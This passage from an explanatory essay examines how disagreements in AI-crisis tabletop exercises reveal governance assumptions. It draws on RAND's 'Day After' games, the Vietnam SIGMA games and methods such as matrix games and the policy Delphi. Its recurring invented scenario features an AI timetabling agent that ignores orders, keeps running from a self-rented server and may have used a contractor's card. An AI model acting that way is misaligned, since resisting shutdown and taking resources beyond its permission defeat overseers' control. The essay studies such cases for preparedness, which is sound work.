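# What disagreements between players in tabletop exercises reveal about AI governance assumptions

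## What is a tabletop exercise, and what do players disagree about?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which a group responds, in turns, to an imagined crisis. The players talk through what they would do and why, without taking any real action, usually to find gaps in a plan in time to fix them. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines a tabletop exercise as having a scripted scenario and an informal, stress-free setting. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's general guide to exercises, has organisers remind players that nobody will fault them for a decision.

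In recent years research institutes and governments have begun running tabletop exercises about artificial intelligence. They give officials, analysts or company staff a crisis that an AI system has caused or made worse, and ask what to do about it. The players often disagree, for example about whether anyone can shut the system down, or whether they are dealing with an attack or a fault. Some of these disagreements rest on beliefs about AI that the players have never had to spell out.

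A few terms recur. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, although some definitions depend instead on how quickly a system could go beyond human level (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Controllability is how far people can direct, restrict or stop an AI system. Loss of control means they no longer can. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. No single company can then switch it off everywhere.

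### An exercise from briefing to report

In an invented incident, a national railway uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to draw up its freight timetables. One Monday, staff notice that the agent has moved forty chemical trains onto a line through a large city. They tell it twice to move the trains back, but it doesn't. Engineers withdraw its password, but new timetables keep arriving from a server that nobody at the railway remembers renting. Nobody has been hurt so far.

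Twelve people sit around a table with this scenario on a sheet of paper. Each has a role, such as transport minister, interior minister or head of the cybersecurity agency. The facilitator, who presents the scenario and leads the discussion, plays the prime minister's security adviser. An AI specialist briefs the group and takes questions. The facilitator then suggests that the government could halt all freight, cut off the rented server and go back to last week's timetable, or let the trains run while the company that built the agent investigates.

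The interior minister wants everything stopped. The transport minister replies that power stations will run short of fuel by Thursday. One player says the agent "refused" two orders, but another objects that the wording in the briefing sheet is only "did not carry out", which could describe a software fault. They debate the verb for five minutes, and most of the group eventually settle for cutting off the server.

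The second turn opens two days later. A neighbouring country's railway has the same trouble, and the rented server was charged to the payment card of a contractor whom the police cannot find. Some players now think a human is responsible. Others answer that an agent with access to the contractor's email could have used the card. The players never find out whether cutting off the server helped, because the organisers wrote the second turn in advance and would have handed out the same page whichever option the group had picked.

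CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) has notetakers record who made each decision, what it was, what triggered it and how the group arrived at it, along with any issue the players left unresolved. Right after play, the players go over what they did and what was missing in a debrief, or "hot wash". The facilitators and notetakers then meet separately to "reconcile conflicting outcomes and solidify common themes". This is reasonable for a county rehearsing a flood, but differences between the players can be lost at this stage, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study them.

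The last step is the after-action report, the organisers' written account of the exercise. CISA's version summarises events, lists strengths and areas for improvement, and attaches a plan with deadlines and people responsible. A report on the railway exercise would very likely recommend a register of AI agents in critical infrastructure, but it might not mention the quarrel over the word "refused".

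### Discussions, wargames and role-plays

In the railway exercise, nobody decided what happened as a result of the players' choices. A wargame requires this step, called adjudication. The working definition in the UK government's *Wargaming Handbook* requires that players' decisions affect events and that events affect their decisions. The handbook also describes wargaming as adversarial challenge, and one team commonly plays the opponent. Umpires can settle results by professional judgement, by fixed rules and data, or by rules that they may overrule. In the loosest method, the players and umpires agree on a result among themselves. Drawing on a remark by Rex Brynen of McGill University, the handbook distinguishes even an informal "seminar game" from a structured discussion in which actions have no consequences.

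A free-form role-play has assigned parts and few rules. Players can try almost anything, and umpires or the group decide whether it works. The UK government cites some evidence that role-play forecasts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert does. But Jones (1985) warned in *On Free-Form Gaming* that such games rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end and are hard to compare with one another in detail. Two AI exercises, Intelligence Rising and the one run by the AI Futures Project, are closer to the free-form end of the range.

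The labels "tabletop exercise" and "game" don't reliably separate the two formats. The American guide classes both as "discussion-based", and RAND, the research organisation behind many of the AI exercises, has used both terms for the same events. A safer test is whether the players' choices changed what happened next. If they did, some arguments will be about the umpire's ruling. Otherwise, a player can argue only with the other players or with whoever wrote the scenario.

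### The "Day After" format

The railway exercise roughly follows a format that RAND developed for nuclear crises in the early 1990s. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to learn how the people who support US defence policymaking would approach the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. They decided against a literature review because only a small part of that community publishes, and against interviews because they would take too long. Questionnaire results would depend too much on the wording, and percentages would suggest more precision than the team could claim. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power, because each game might develop differently, making the players' strategies hard to compare. Running the game would also have distracted the researchers from observing it.

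They chose a three-step exercise instead. Groups of six to twelve people, acting as advisers to the president, first met on "the Day Of", when a crisis had upset the nuclear status quo. They met again on "the Day After", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Then they went back to "the Day Before", months or years earlier, to ask what policy might have prevented or softened the crisis. Each step ended with a memo to the president. Across four scenarios, 239 people took part in at least one exercise.

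Millot and colleagues claimed no statistical weight for their results, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. They set out the policies under discussion and the assumptions behind each. The case for abolishing nearly all nuclear weapons, for instance, depended on American conventional forces remaining vastly superior to any adversary's. Someone who doubted that had a reason to reject the policy even if they cared just as much about nuclear war. The format therefore served from the start to map disagreement at least as much as to choose the best policy.

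RAND next applied it to attacks through computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995, revising it as it went. Senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries played through a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia, set around the year 2000. They disagreed about how to handle attacks that might come from abroad or from inside the country. Some would consider radically mixing domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence, while others strongly opposed any mixing. They broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it in a crisis.

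The organisers looked for a consensus on how serious the threat was and did not find one, but they noticed that opinion almost always shifted towards seeing it as more serious during an exercise. Molander and colleagues' own views had shifted the same way, which they attributed to time spent on hard problems. They may be right, but a long session of imaginary attacks may also make real ones seem more likely, and the exercise provided no way to separate the two explanations.

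The AI version is lighter. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour session for ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation, with two turns set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the four runs they report (a run is one group playing an exercise once), the players sat as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They represented the interests of their assigned office but were not bound by them. At the end, the facilitator asked them to look back at their first responses. Only some runs still include "The Day Before". RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and identify the issues that decisions depended on. There is no opposing team and nobody plays the AI, so players have to infer its purposes from the briefing or make their own assumptions about them.

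RAND now runs these exercises on a large scale. Around October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which comes to thirteen or fourteen people per run. The latest figure, on RAND's undated web page for its *"Day After" AGI Games*, is "hundreds". Published reports cover far fewer runs. Girven mentions a report on six, Smith and colleagues cover four, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, cover ten with 119 participants. Governments also help organise exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each, fifteen to twenty senior German, Dutch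 or French officials played a cabinet. Non-profits such as the AI Futures Project run their own exercises.

### Five kinds of dispute

Smith and colleagues observed that when players needed to make a judgement on some key issue, the need often came out as tension or disagreement among them. CISA's notetakers would log that as an unresolved issue and leave it there. But people at the same table can be at odds over quite different sorts of thing, and only some of these have to do with AI. The railway exercise could produce at least five:

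- A dispute about the facts of the scenario: was the rented server already running before Monday?
- A dispute about how AI behaves: if engineers cut the server off, will the agent start up somewhere else?
- A dispute about values and priorities: is a week of fuel shortages a fair price for keeping chemicals out of the city?
- A dispute that comes from an assigned role: the transport minister defends the trains because trains are her department.
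- A dispute about whether a move or a scenario is possible at all: "A timetabling program can't rent a server."

Disputes about how AI behaves directly concern assumptions about AI. For example, Shenk and colleagues list as a contested issue whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats.

Most disputes about the facts of the scenario are of little interest, since the facilitator can end them by reading the briefing sheet aloud. But when the sheet has no answer, players fill the gap with their own beliefs. For example, the organisers left open who rented the server, so players answer from what they believe about AI or about contractors. A player who blames the agent must think that such a program would use somebody else's payment card to keep itself running.

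Two players can agree on what the agent will do next and still disagree about how much the fuel shortages matter. A dispute purely about values therefore provides no information about AI, but such disputes may be rare. The player who would keep the trains moving may care less about the city, or may think an accident is unlikely. A facilitator can find out which by asking whether he would still keep them moving if he were sure that one would derail.

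Roles make it harder to tell what players themselves believe. When players take their roles as lightly as RAND asks them to, it is hard to tell whether the player acting as transport minister is speaking for her ministry or for herself. Her argument might be good evidence of how a real ministry would behave in a crisis, but it is weak evidence of what she believes about AI unless she repeats it out of role in the debrief.

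A dispute about whether an event is possible may or may not reveal an assumption about AI, depending on why the player doubts it. A player who thinks no timetabling program could rent a server is making an assumption about what AI can do. One who thinks the government could never halt the agent may expect copies to spread faster than engineers can delete them, which is an assumption about controllability. Or the player may know that the ministry has no legal power over a private data centre, which would be true whatever the software was. Some of these doubts never reach the notes, because a player who finds the premise absurd can keep quiet and play along.

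## Why treat the disputes, and not the outcome, as the evidence?

The outcome of an exercise, whether that means how a run ends or the course of action the players finally recommend, is weak evidence about anything outside the exercise. A result such as "the cabinet shut the system down" or "the United States lost" depends on what the organisers wrote into the scenario, on who decided what the players' moves achieved, and usually on very few runs. The players' arguments have some of the same weaknesses, but they can support the more modest claim that informed people disagree about some particular thing and would act differently because of it.

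### What an outcome depends on

The railway exercise would have ended in the same state whatever the players chose. The players' final recommendation is somewhat better evidence because they made it themselves, but it is a compromise. If seven people want to halt all freight and five want to keep the trains running, they may settle on cutting off the server, which was nobody's first choice.

In games with umpires, the umpires' beliefs also affect the result. If they think an AI system can copy itself out of a data centre within an hour, players who try to contain it will fail, and people may mistake the failure for a finding about AI.

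A game's design and the choice of players can even reverse its result. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built rival political-military games about nuclear weapons. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch and the social scientists held back. By the 1960s, RAND researchers were studying such effects. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) used three games about imagined European crises to examine how a game's structure affects decisions and how escalation in games compares with escalation in real crises.

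The small number of runs is also a problem. Even if all four groups in Smith and colleagues' report had recommended the same one of two options, their agreement could have been chance. If such groups were evenly divided in general, four would all agree one time in eight. More runs would only partly help, because organisers don't choose players at random.

In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts through RAND's internal mail about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games. Levine was sceptical of the games, and Schelling defended them. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (1991) because he thought the issues were still relevant.

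In a 1987 essay discussed in the blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020), Schelling wrote that no one, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. He therefore thought it useful to play through a situation with other people and talk about it afterwards. By this reasoning, a game is useful if someone raises a possibility the others had missed, even if it doesn't end the way a real crisis would.

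Edward Parson, who works mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, took a compatible view in a 1996 chapter, *What Can You Learn from a Game?* According to the blog post *Parson* (2007), he thought complex games unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can repeat them under controlled conditions. He also doubted that they could teach decision-makers what a policy problem is like, since the designers would need to have built something true and important into the game and to understand it better than the players do.

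Parson saw more value in games as a source of new ideas. For this to work, players need to be able to criticise the design as the designers' equals, then test the game's lessons against their own experience in a critical debrief. On this view, a player who objects that a timetabling program can't rent a server is contributing to the research.

### From a split over action to a belief

Players in an exercise all hear the same briefing, so if two of them recommend different actions, the difference must come from their beliefs, values or roles. If they have the same role and agree on how bad each possible mistake would be, any remaining disagreement should come from their beliefs.

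Players who disagree after reading the same briefing usually hold different beliefs, but not always. One player may have misread the briefing or made a slip in reasoning, though this often comes out once somebody asks why. A cybersecurity official may also know of a real incident that the others have never heard of. In that case their beliefs do differ, and she can explain hers.

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, either a rival state or a rogue AI (an AI system that acts outside anyone's control) has knocked out a country's power grid. A minister must choose between cooperating with the rival to contain the AI and mobilising against the rival. Cooperating when the rival was to blame causes a loss of 10, mobilising when the AI was to blame causes a loss of 6, and the right choice causes no loss.

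Let *p* be the chance that the AI is to blame. The expected cost of cooperating is then 10 × (1 − *p*), and the expected cost of mobilising is 6 × *p*. Cooperating is better only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 6 × *p*, which means that *p* must be greater than 10/16, or 0.625. Four players advise the minister:

| Player | Chance that the AI is to blame | Cost of wrongly cooperating | Expected cost of cooperating | Expected cost of mobilising | Advice |
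|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 3 | Mobilise |
| B | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 4.8 | Cooperate |
| C | 0.7 | 10 | 3 | 4.2 | Cooperate |
| D | 0.7 | 20 | 6 | 4.2 | Mobilise |

A and B agree on how bad each mistake would be but disagree about who is to blame. C and D agree about who is to blame, but D thinks wrongly trusting the rival would be twice as bad as C does, which raises D's threshold to 20/26, or about 0.77. A notetaker who wrote down only the advice would record the same dispute for both pairs. If the facilitator told everyone to assume a 0.7 chance that the AI was to blame, A would switch to B's advice, but C and D would still disagree.

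Agreement can mislead in the same way. A and D both say "mobilise", although A thinks the AI is as likely as not to be the culprit and D thinks it probably is. If the group's final recommendation is to mobilise, the after-action report may present them as allies.

The heat of an argument is also a poor guide to how far apart two players are. With the original costs, players at 0.62 and 0.63 would give opposite advice, while players at 0.65 and 0.95 would both cooperate and might never learn how much they differ. A dispute does, however, identify a belief that matters to the decision.

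A claim about a disagreement needs less evidence than a forecast does. A researcher needs many runs, with representative players and a realistic scenario, to say that cabinets would usually mobilise. One well-recorded argument may be enough to show that informed people disagree about whether an AI could have done what the scenario describes, and that the answer changes their advice, though it won't show how common either view is.

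Different questions therefore call for different exercises. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), Elizabeth Bartels advised people who commission games that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Her 2020 work for RAND includes a category of games that draw out experts' mental models, their pictures of how the parts of a problem fit together. An AI exercise makes most sense as a game of this kind. Nobody has yet lived through the crises in these scenarios, so experts' mental models are much of what the organisers have to work with.

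### Bombing North Vietnam

In the 1960s the Pentagon ran a series of games called SIGMA about the growing war in Vietnam. Their outcomes turned out to be largely right, which makes the games a hard test for the argument so far.

The underlying disagreement was about what the North Vietnamese leaders wanted. Harold Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes an early 1964 proposal by Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning. Rostow believed that a credible threat to bomb the North's industry would make its leaders call off the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, because Ho Chi Minh now had "an industrial complex to protect". A working group under Robert Johnson, of Rostow's own planning council, answered that the leaders cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about their factories, so they would endure the bombing and escalate in turn.

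The Joint Chiefs of Staff tested the bombing plan in a game, SIGMA I-64, from 6 to 9 April 1964. It had three teams of about fifteen: Blue for the American side, Red for the enemy, and Control, which ran the game. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists the adjudication as "free", so the umpires used their own judgement to decide results. Blue bombed the North, and the North responded by sending more troops south. Blue then had to choose between widening the war, which risked bringing in China, and backing down, which would damage American credibility. On the last day General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said that somebody had rigged the game.

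SIGMA II-64 followed in September, a month after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, with LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, among the players. Blue destroyed every target on its original list, but fighters kept moving into the South. On the first day, Control refused to let Red bring in Chinese troops or Blue use nuclear weapons, so other umpires might have produced a very different war. The organisers concluded that bombing would strengthen the North's will to resist.

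This result did not settle the argument. LeMay wanted a short, overwhelming air campaign instead of gradual pressure, so he could accept that gradual bombing had failed in the game and still believe that bombing would work. In October George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a 67-page critique of the case for bombing. William Bundy, another senior State Department official, circulated his own long paper that month, but it did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3* records that the government began a graduated programme of military action against the North in December. A sustained bombing campaign began the following year.

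The argument also went on inside the games. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that Blue and Control were still debating in 1966 when or how bombing could bring the North to negotiate a truce. They also say that the games made CIA director John McCone less confident in strategic bombing. If so, the effect was slow or small. According to Ford's longer history for the CIA, McCone wrote in May 1964, some weeks after the first of that year's games, that air attacks might prove conclusive.

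Schneider and Ganz stress that the SIGMA games kept pointing to a costly quagmire even when the organisers changed the scenario, the rules and the players. That consistency is about the best evidence outcomes can offer, and it deserved more attention than it got. But the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran all the games, so the results could have agreed because of how that staff saw the war. In 1964 nobody could rule this out from the results. At a Hoover Institution (2024) event about SIGMA, Schneider warned against judging a game by whether it predicts the future. She values games for what they reveal about the reasoning behind decisions and the beliefs people bring to them.

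The disputes were more useful to officials than the outcome. After SIGMA I-64, Ford and another CIA officer who had played in it sent McCone a private memo. They complained of widespread "facile assumptions" at the game that bombing would weaken the North's ability to support the war and make its leaders call off the guerrillas. They argued that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South, so even cutting them off from the North would not guarantee victory. Intelligence officers could look for evidence of where the Viet Cong's strength came from.

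The memo also shows that a game's outcome can badly misrepresent what the players believed. The bombing strategy had failed by the end of the game, but according to two people who were there, many of the players had assumed it would work. Someone who knew only the outcome might have concluded that the players expected it to fail.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the United States military held Millennium Challenge, a very large exercise that combined simulation with live forces. Its planners wanted to test new ways of fighting in which better sensors and communications would let American forces defeat an enemy quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He struck first, by unexpected means, and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation.

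The organisers put the ships back into play and tightened the limits on both sides. The American side then won, and Van Riper protested that the organisers had scripted the result. Bartels calls the exercise a "famously failed wargame".

There was a reasonable case for refloating the ships, since the military had brought in thousands of people for several weeks and stopping after the first battle would have wasted most of that time. But the final victory then provided no evidence on Van Riper's question of whether a weaker enemy could do serious damage before the American advantages came into play. His early success didn't prove that it could, either, because that result also depended on how the simulation treated missiles and ships' defences. Restoring the fleet didn't settle this disagreement, which is the part of the exercise that people still argue about.

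### Three objections

Even a carefully recorded dispute does not show who is right, but it can help researchers decide which evidence to look for. RAND interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters, along with some defectors, and published its findings in March 1965. Mai Elliott, a historian of RAND's work in Vietnam, told the Hoover Institution event that the interviewers had found highly motivated people who saw the Americans as new colonial occupiers. By asking the other side directly, RAND obtained evidence about whether threats would make it give up. Similarly, if players disagree about whether an AI agent would copy itself to another server, researchers will learn more from testing agents than from holding another exercise.

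A harder problem is that the most dangerous assumption may be one that everybody shares. Nobody argues about it, so it never appears in the notes. In the invented example above, all four players assume that either the rival or the AI is to blame. None of them considers that the rival, or a criminal group, might have released the AI. They could argue at length about the value of *p* without noticing this assumption.

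The best available remedy is to bring in people who are unlikely to share the assumption. Specialists on Southeast Asia played the North Vietnamese government in the 1964 games, according to an article by H. R. McMaster quoted in the blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009). Van Riper did something similar in 2002 by refusing to fight as his opponents expected. Outsiders can also read the notes afterwards. The two CIA officers who wrote to McCone thought the players had badly underestimated public opinion among American voters, in Congress and abroad. Control made much the same complaint about the American team in 1966.

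This remedy is weaker for AI. A specialist on Vietnam could draw on years of study of a real government, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system that has escaped human control. The RAND exercises also have no opposing team. Organisers can invite engineers, diplomats and open sceptics of AI risk, and compare groups, but nobody will notice an assumption that all the participants and the analyst share. The fact that nobody disputes a belief is therefore no evidence that it is safe to rely on.

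Finally, players may argue for show, perhaps to impress a superior, defend a department's budget or relieve boredom. Even then, a player who wants to persuade will usually choose a claim that colleagues might accept, so the argument is evidence that the group considers the claim respectable, though not that the player believes it.

One way to check whether players are arguing for show is to see if they repeat the argument to a smaller audience. Ford and his colleague set out their objections in a private memo. Ball asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks when a recent war game had shown them to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer. There was not much to gain by performing in either case. LeMay is harder to judge because he consistently believed in heavy bombing but also led the service that would have carried it out.

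## How does an analyst get from an argument at the table to an assumption?

Suppose the interior minister and the head of the cybersecurity agency argue about the rented server in the railway exercise, and the notetaker writes "discussed whether cutting off the server is enough". The note is accurate, but an analyst couldn't identify an assumption from it. A fuller note would record that the minister expected the agent to start up again elsewhere and so wanted all freight halted, while the agency head thought it had no other machine to run on and was content to cut off the server. An analyst can turn that into a claim that the minister believes and the agency head doesn't: "The agent can move to another machine without human help."

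To identify the assumption behind an argument, someone has to write the argument down, ask the players about it in the debrief, and code it, which means sorting it with other arguments on the same subject. Someone else should then check the coding.

### What the notetaker writes down

In the runs that Smith and colleagues report, a dedicated notetaker listened for the key issues players were grappling with and for the capabilities and "playbooks" (ready-made plans) they wished the government had. The notetaker recorded both the points players made outright and those the discussion only implied. The analysts who later compared the runs had watched the sessions themselves and used the notes to check their memories.

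This is easy enough to repeat many times, and analysts who were in the room can tell a passing remark from an argument that held up the meeting. Comparing runs also guards against giving one talkative player too much weight. If four groups with different members all get stuck on the same question, it is probably not just one person's preoccupation. However, the organisers made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so later groups were given a slightly different prompt.

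A notetaker who records what a discussion implied is already interpreting it. A player who keeps asking who holds the agent's weights may doubt that anyone can stop the agent, or may want to know whom to sue. If the notes say only "players want a register of model weights", nobody reading them can tell which concern the player had.

The published procedure mentions no transcripts, private votes or counts of how many players held each view. Fifty people played in the four runs, but Smith and colleagues give frequencies by run ("in all exercises") or in words such as "many" and "some". For example, players in two runs disagreed about what civilians should do in the crisis, but a reader can't tell whether the groups split evenly or one person disagreed with ten others.

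Smith and colleagues also convert each key issue into something the government needs to find out or be able to do. That suits a project about preparedness, but it means the report records a disagreement over who carried out an attack as a need for better attribution and leaves out the people who disagreed. Shenk and colleagues kept the same headings in 2026.

Organisers could fix much of this without recording the discussion, which might inhibit serving officials. Before and after each discussion, every player could write on a card which option they favour, what belief most supports it and how sure they are of that belief. This would take perhaps five minutes of a two-hour session, and it would show whether a player who fell silent had changed her mind or merely given up.

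### Questions for the debrief

Most debriefing theory comes from people who use games to teach. In 1992 Linda Lederman divided a debrief into three phases, in which players recall and analyse what happened, work out what it meant to each of them, and then generalise to life outside the game. The same year, Barbara Steinwachs had players describe the game, look for analogies with the real world, and apply what they had learned. David Crookall, a long-time editor of the journal *Simulation & Gaming*, later argued that players learn mainly from the debriefing, not the game. Willy Kriz uses a longer sequence of questions that starts with how the players feel and includes "what would have happened if...?"

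The military tradition is more practical. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, describes a common sequence that covers what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve. This works for a fire drill, where everyone agrees on what a good result would be. The "what if" questions and the comparison with reality are more useful for tracing assumptions, because a player who explains why the game was unrealistic has to state a belief about the real world.

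The best single question is probably "What would have changed your recommendation?" The answer may point to a belief, a value or a role, and follow-up questions can help separate them. The player who acted as interior minister might answer like this:

| Question | Answer | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| What would have changed your recommendation? | Proof that the agent had no copy anywhere else. | The advice depends on a belief about controllability. |
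| How likely did you think a second copy was? | About two in three. | The analyst can compare this with other players' estimates. |
| With that proof, would anything still have worried you? | Yes, even a small risk of a derailment in the city. | Part of the dispute is about values and would outlast the proof. |
| Would you have said the same as transport minister? | I'd have asked for one more day. | Part of the position came with the role. |

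It would be better to ask players about their first responses in writing, before the second turn begins. Smith and colleagues' players looked back on theirs after learning from the briefing that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. A player who had blamed a foreign state an hour earlier would find it hard to remember how sure she had been, and might be reluctant to admit it.

Researchers have also looked for the sources of disagreement without using a game. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters differed greatly over risks to humanity. It followed this in April and May 2023 with a structured collaboration between people who disagreed about AI risk, to find out why. Participants in such a project can spend weeks on a question that an exercise covers in ten minutes, but they do not have to choose a course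 of action under pressure.

There is good evidence that debriefs improve performance, but not that they help analysts find assumptions. In 2013 Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with a total sample size of 2,136, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.67. People or teams who held debriefs scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on average than those who did not. The 25% improvement they report matches a change in rank, from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 75th, rather than a 25% higher score. Without three unusually large results, the effect was 0.54.

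Keiser and Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies found a somewhat larger average effect, 0.79, on a wider range of outcomes. According to QIC-WD, these included attitudes, knowledge and teamwork as well as task performance.

The two meta-analyses conflict on details that matter to an organiser. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams reviewing their own performance did better when they led the review themselves. They also found that a video or other objective record helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference. Neither pair measured whether a debrief uncovered the beliefs behind a decision, and a team can get much better at a drill without noticing its assumptions.

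### Matrix games

A matrix game requires players to give their reasons, which players in an ordinary tabletop exercise do only if someone happens to ask. A player announces a move, the result it should have and the reasons it should work, and other players then give reasons why it would fail. University XP's *What Are Matrix Games* (2025) credits Chris Engle with developing the format in 1992, largely for education, though other accounts date it to 1988.

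Umpires have several ways of keeping the arguments short. OpAnalytics describes one called "pros and cons", in which a player argues for a result and the others summarise the case against it, and another that limits each player to their three best reasons. The umpire then sets the odds and rolls dice. Under one common rule, a move succeeds if two dice total seven or more, a 58% chance. Each good reason for the move adds one to the roll, and each good reason against it subtracts one, so one unanswered reason in favour raises the chance to 72% and one unanswered objection lowers it to 42%.

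In the railway exercise, the head of the cybersecurity agency might announce that her staff will stop the agent by cutting off its rented server. She argues that the hosting company will cooperate and that the agent has no other account. The interior minister objects that the agent rented one server without anyone noticing, so it could rent another. Before anyone rolls the dice, the players have listed what they think the move's success depends on, though the roll itself provides no evidence about AI.

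Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, uses matrix games partly for this purpose. Its paper *Beyond the Matrix* recommends them for defining a problem, identifying its variables and drawing out expert judgement, which analysts can then examine by other means. Professional Wargaming's *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016) lists speed and flexibility among the games' strengths. The weaknesses it lists include the need for an experienced facilitator, the lack of numbers and the advantage for players who are good with words.

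That last weakness matters for research because a fluent player can make a belief look better supported than it is. Players also have an incentive to argue for their own moves whether or not they expect them to work. It would help if all players wrote down their own odds before hearing the umpire's. If the agency head argues persuasively that the server is the agent's only refuge but gives her own move a 30% chance of working, the analyst should treat the 30% as her actual view.

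### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff set out this method in a 1981 book for managers facing a difficult choice of plan. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979) had already proposed a systematic procedure for uncovering the assumptions behind a policy, analysing their effect and challenging them. They drew on earlier work in which planners tested a strategy by opposing it.

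In the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, organisers form groups of six to eight people who get on well. They make the groups as different from one another as possible in knowledge and outlook, and give each a different policy or perspective. Each group meets separately, may list everyone with a stake in the issue, and writes down its assumptions. In Kilmann Diagnostics' *Assumptional Analysis*, members write down what would have to be true of each stakeholder for their conclusion to hold, however obvious or ridiculous it looks. They investigate later whether these assumptions are true.

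For each assumption, the group then considers whether it would matter if the opposite were true, and drops the assumption if it would not. Members rate the rest by importance and certainty. They treat assumptions that are both important and certain as the "bedrock" of the policy, while important but uncertain ones may need research. The groups then present their lists to each other, taking only clarifying questions at first, and debate them. Any assumption they still can't agree on becomes an issue to investigate, with a plan for getting the missing information.

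In the railway exercise, a group defending a complete halt might have to write that power stations can manage until engineers find the fault. A group that wanted to keep the trains running might write that the company that built the agent will quickly find out what went wrong and tell the government the truth. Nobody may have said either aloud during the exercise.

This is the method's main advantage over listening to arguments, since it can bring out beliefs that nobody has challenged. But it only partly solves the problem of shared assumptions. A mistake that all the groups make will probably end up in the bedrock, where they are most likely to build on it, so an analyst should be especially suspicious of that part of the grid. The groups may also reword a disputed assumption until everyone can accept it. That is sensible for a company that has to act soon, but a researcher should keep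 the original wording.

### The policy Delphi

People in a room know who is speaking, and Murray Turoff listed the familiar consequences for committees: one domineering member takes over, people hesitate to contradict their superiors, and nobody likes to abandon a position they have taken in public. A Delphi study avoids much of this by having people answer questionnaires anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again.

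Delphi studies originally sought consensus among similar experts. Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 to bring out the strongest opposing views instead. In his chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), he argued that a policy issue has no experts, only "informed advocates and referees". In a policy Delphi, ten to fifty people agree on how to state the issue, then list the options and take initial positions. The organisers collect the reasons behind any disagreements, and participants evaluate those reasons before reconsidering the options.

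Turoff considered four rating scales the minimum. Participants rate options for desirability and feasibility, and the supporting arguments for importance and confidence, meaning how sure they are that an argument is valid. They can decline to judge an item, but none of the scales has a neutral midpoint. These separate ratings help considerably to separate values from beliefs. Two officials may both think it very desirable for the government to switch off a private server, yet disagree completely about whether doing so would stop the agent.

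Turoff also wanted designers to find out whether a disagreement came from uncertainty or from self-interest. One way to look for self-interest is to add up the gaps between subgroups' average ratings, a measure he took from Jerry Schneider. Suppose that on a four-point confidence scale, officials average 1.5 for some statement, engineers 2.0 and company staff 3.5. The gaps between pairs of groups are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, which total 4.0. If the averages for another statement are 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, the total is only 0.8. The larger total is a reason to ask company staff why their ratings differ, but it doesn't prove that they are protecting their employer, since they may know something that the others don't.

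One drawback of questionnaires is that they take time to write, and Turoff allowed a month or more for the first one. He also found that votes on policy items were very sensitive to how he phrased them. He advised splitting up compound statements such as "A and B are true", though he liked ones of the form "if A, then B". Answering a questionnaire at a desk is also very different from deciding in a crisis. An organiser could get some of the benefits of both methods by running an exercise first, then asking the players to vote anonymously, in two rounds, on a dozen of the statements they had argued about.

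### Does structured conflict produce better assumptions?

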